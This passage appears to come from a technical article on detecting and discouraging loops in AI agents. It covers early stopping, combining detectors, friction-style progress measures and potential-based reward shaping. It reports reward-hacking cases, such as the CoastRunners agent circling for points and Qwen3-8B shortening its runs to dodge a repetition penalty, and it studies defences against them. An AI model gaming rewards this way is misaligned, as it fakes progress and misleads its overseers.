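Ending the run saved 13% of the steps and lost a similar share of the successes. The other responses made little difference. With 300 tasks per response, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

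A warning helps only if the agent acts on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept querying a source after judging its results useless. No model succeeded as often when it was told the stopping rule as when software enforced it. Telling agents their step limit mostly led them to use all of it. With a limit of 8 actions they typically answered at the eighth, and with a limit of 16 at the sixteenth, without succeeding more often.

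Handing a turn to a stronger model lets a run that was going well continue, but doing so at every repeat would be expensive with Qwen3-8B, because more than half of all runs would need the stronger model. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* instead ends the attempt but keeps the agent's edits for the next one.

Whether stopping pays depends on what the saved computation can buy. Suppose a flagged run still succeeds with probability p and needs r more tokens, while a new attempt succeeds with probability s and takes T tokens. Restarting gives more successes per token only if

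s/T > p/r.

For Qwen3-8B at its first repeat, p is about 15% and s about 22%. Restarting is worthwhile only if the rest of the run would take more than about two thirds as much compute as a whole new attempt. This may still overstate the case for restarting, because runs that loop may be on harder tasks, where a new attempt would also be less likely than average to succeed.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two policies by replaying recorded runs on 250 coding tasks under fixed token budgets. One policy relied on stopping runs early, and the other used past success rates and token use to choose which tasks to attempt. The early-stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, and adding early stopping to the other policy did not help. Simulated monitors helped only when their within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors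 had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

Stopping a run early looks better when the aim is to spend less rather than to solve more tasks. *BAGEN* (2026) tested ending a run when the agent predicted that it could not finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator who pays for each token and gains little from each success might accept that trade-off.

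### Combining detectors

The simplest ways to combine two alarms are to respond when either goes off or only when both do. Suppose each catches 60% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. Responding to either catches 84% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 19%, while requiring both catches 36% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Combining signals that measure nearly the same thing, such as distinct cells and entropy, helps much less.

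Rules that seem similar can flag very different sets of runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked for three identical calls in a row and for consecutive reasoning steps with more than 75% overlap in wording. For one model, 12.4% of runs had repeated calls but only 3.6% had repeated reasoning, so most runs with repeated calls did not also have repeated reasoning. In the paper's example of repeated calls, an agent submits "HEAD NORTH" three times. As with run A's first three moves, the calls alone don't show whether the agent was making progress.

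*Beyond Memory* (2026) combines three scores between 0 and 1: how persistently a requirement has stayed unmet (G), how little progress the agent has recorded (S), and how often it has returned to an earlier set of beliefs about the task (R). A geometric mean of the three is 0 whenever any one of them is 0, so it misses an agent that stalls without returning to old beliefs. The maximum goes wrong in the other direction, because it raises an alarm for any unmet requirement even while the agent is working towards it. The paper's measure amounts to

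G × max(S, R),

which is high only if a requirement is still open and the agent is either standing still or going round in circles.

Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information*, use a similar product, which they call friction. For a single requirement it is roughly

μ × D × (1 − v).

Here μ measures how closely the latest observation resembles earlier ones, v is the share of the requirement that the agent has met so far, and D shrinks when the latest step added something. Repetition therefore counts only while the requirement is not fully met and the agent is gaining nothing.

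The researchers used the same settings and alarm threshold in eight domains, and in three of them they inserted loops to test the alarm. When a simulated robot arm circled an object without grasping it, friction detected the loop with an AUROC of 0.98. When the arm held still after placing the object, the AUROC was 0.50, as intended, because there was nothing left to do. The results were less clear in a grid world, where the AUROC was 0.88 for loops in unexplored areas but still 0.72 in areas the agent had finished exploring, and in a survival game, where it was 0.77. Inserted loops may also be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally.

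Friction requires someone to declare the requirements and define how observations count towards them, so it is not a general progress signal. What the alarm can detect depends on that definition. In recorded counselling sessions, the monitor flagged about 35% of exchanges both in counselling that experts had rated good and in counselling they had rated poor. In the parcel corridor, if delivery counts only on arrival and observations include only the cell, friction would be high for much of run A's walk back. Run C would have low friction throughout, because its observations are always new.

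The amount of compute that signals need can also determine how to combine them. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) first checks signals that need little compute, then a measure of quality that needs a lot, and ends with an unconditional limit that guarantees the process stops.

### When the signal becomes a reward

Training on a reward that rates run C too highly produces more runs like C. Suppose an agent in the corridor earns 1 point for each distinct cell and P points for delivering the parcel within ten steps. Run A earns 6 + P points and run C earns 11, so delivering the parcel earns more only if P is greater than 5. In a real task, the operator rarely knows how much reward an agent could collect by ignoring the goal.

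Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent could collect reward by riding in circles because it was not penalised for moving away from the goal. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres earns the reward for 40 metres of progress, although the bicycle ends where it began.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a similar case at OpenAI in 2016. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximize the score found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. The score had been a reasonable measure of progress for people who were trying to win.

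An agent can avoid a penalty for repetition by taking fewer steps. When Chen and colleagues penalised each exact repeat during training, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 15.0%. But its runs also shrank from 15.0 steps to 6.4, and its success rate hardly changed. At points where the untrained agent had looped, the penalised agent chose to finish the task 26% of the time, about as often as the agent trained with DeLoop.

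Panagopoulos and colleagues report better results with friction as a penalty. They trained agents to obtain eight facts about a missing person by questioning a simulated witness. In one test, the software ended an interview as soon as friction passed the alarm threshold. Agents trained with the friction penalty obtained 7.1 of the eight facts on average, compared with 3.5 for agents with a penalty on repeated or fruitless questions and 2.4 for agents with neither penalty. Merely showing an agent the signals didn't help (1.7 facts).

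This test favours the friction penalty because it ended interviews based on the same measure that the penalty had trained the agents to keep low. When interviews could run to their normal length, every type of agent obtained at least 7.7 of the eight facts, so the penalty had little room to improve ordinary performance. The experiment does show that an agent can learn to keep friction low and still do its task.

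### Rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward does not change which behaviour is best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each step by

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the rewards over n steps add up to

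[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1})] = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the agent returns to its starting state, s_n equals s_0 and the total is zero. If the potential had been minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle would have earned 2r on one half of each lap and lost 2r on the other, so circling would have earned nothing.

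A run can still earn extra reward because of the state it ends in. If the potential in the corridor is the number of the agent's cell, C earns 10 and A earns 0. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy by Grzes, which sets the potential to zero at the last step. C then earns 1 on each of its first nine steps and loses 9 on the last, so both runs earn a total of 0 from the potential, and only the reward for delivery separates them.

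Such a reward can guide an agent while it learns, but it can't replace a reward for the task, because on its own it makes all complete runs from the same start equally good. So if nobody can check the task and an operator uses a general signal instead, the theorem offers no protection.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

The original theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, and novelty bonuses don't fit that form. Under the visit-count bonus of 1/√N, for example, the corridor agent earns 1 for moving from cell 0 to cell 1 and 0.71 for moving back, a total of 1.71. Rewards from a potential would cancel over the same round trip. The bonus for a cell also changes with each visit, so no fixed set of potentials could produce it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that such bonuses may change the best policy, although they often help agents explore.

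Forbes and colleagues extend the guarantee to bonuses that depend on the agent's history. Their method pays the bonus as usual until the last step of a run, then takes all of it back. If F_t is the bonus at step t and the run has N steps, numbered from 0, the last reward is

−(γ^{1−N} F_0 + γ^{2−N} F_1 + … + γ^{−1} F_{N−2}).

The powers of γ offset the discount on the late deduction, so the discounted total is exactly zero. Without discounting, the visit bonus would give run C 9 points over nine steps and run A 7.8, and each run would lose all the points it had gained on the last step.

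The proof covers only bonuses that don't depend on the agent's future actions. These include the usual prediction-error and visit-count bonuses but not empowerment, which depends partly on future actions.

Taking everything back at once may teach an agent that states near the end of a run are bad, even when the goal is there. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the rewards and the final correction both average around zero.

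Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was larger for states the agent had visited less often in that run. The table gives the number of training steps before each agent reliably reached the goal, and the average length of its runs afterwards.

| Reward | Small bonus | Medium bonus | Large bonus |
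|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million; 35.9 steps | Never | Never |
| With an ordinary bonus | 1.46 million; 37.3 steps | 2.88 million; 60.5 steps | 6.07 million; 62.0 steps |
| With the bonus taken back | 2.29 million; 37.1 steps | Never | Never |
| With the average subtracted and the rest taken back | 1.67 million; 36.4 steps | 1.67 million; 51.8 steps | 1.26 million; 51.2 steps |

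The task-only agent's results differ between columns because the discount factor also changed after the first setting. With the larger bonuses, the version that subtracts the average learned fastest and took the shortest routes. With the small bonus, an ordinary bonus led to slightly faster learning. The simpler version has the same guarantee but never learned the task in two of the three settings, so a proof about the best policy does not ensure that training will find it. A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), limits its claim about preventing gaming to agents that have converged to an optimal policy.

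In a second environment, the agent had to walk along a cliff without falling off. An agent with a bonus from random network distillation kept exploring and never reached the goal. The version with the average subtracted did as well as an agent with no bonus, in a world small enough to explore without one. When the researchers lengthened the cliff to 50 cells, that version earned more reward than the agent without a bonus, but no agent learned to reach the goal reliably.
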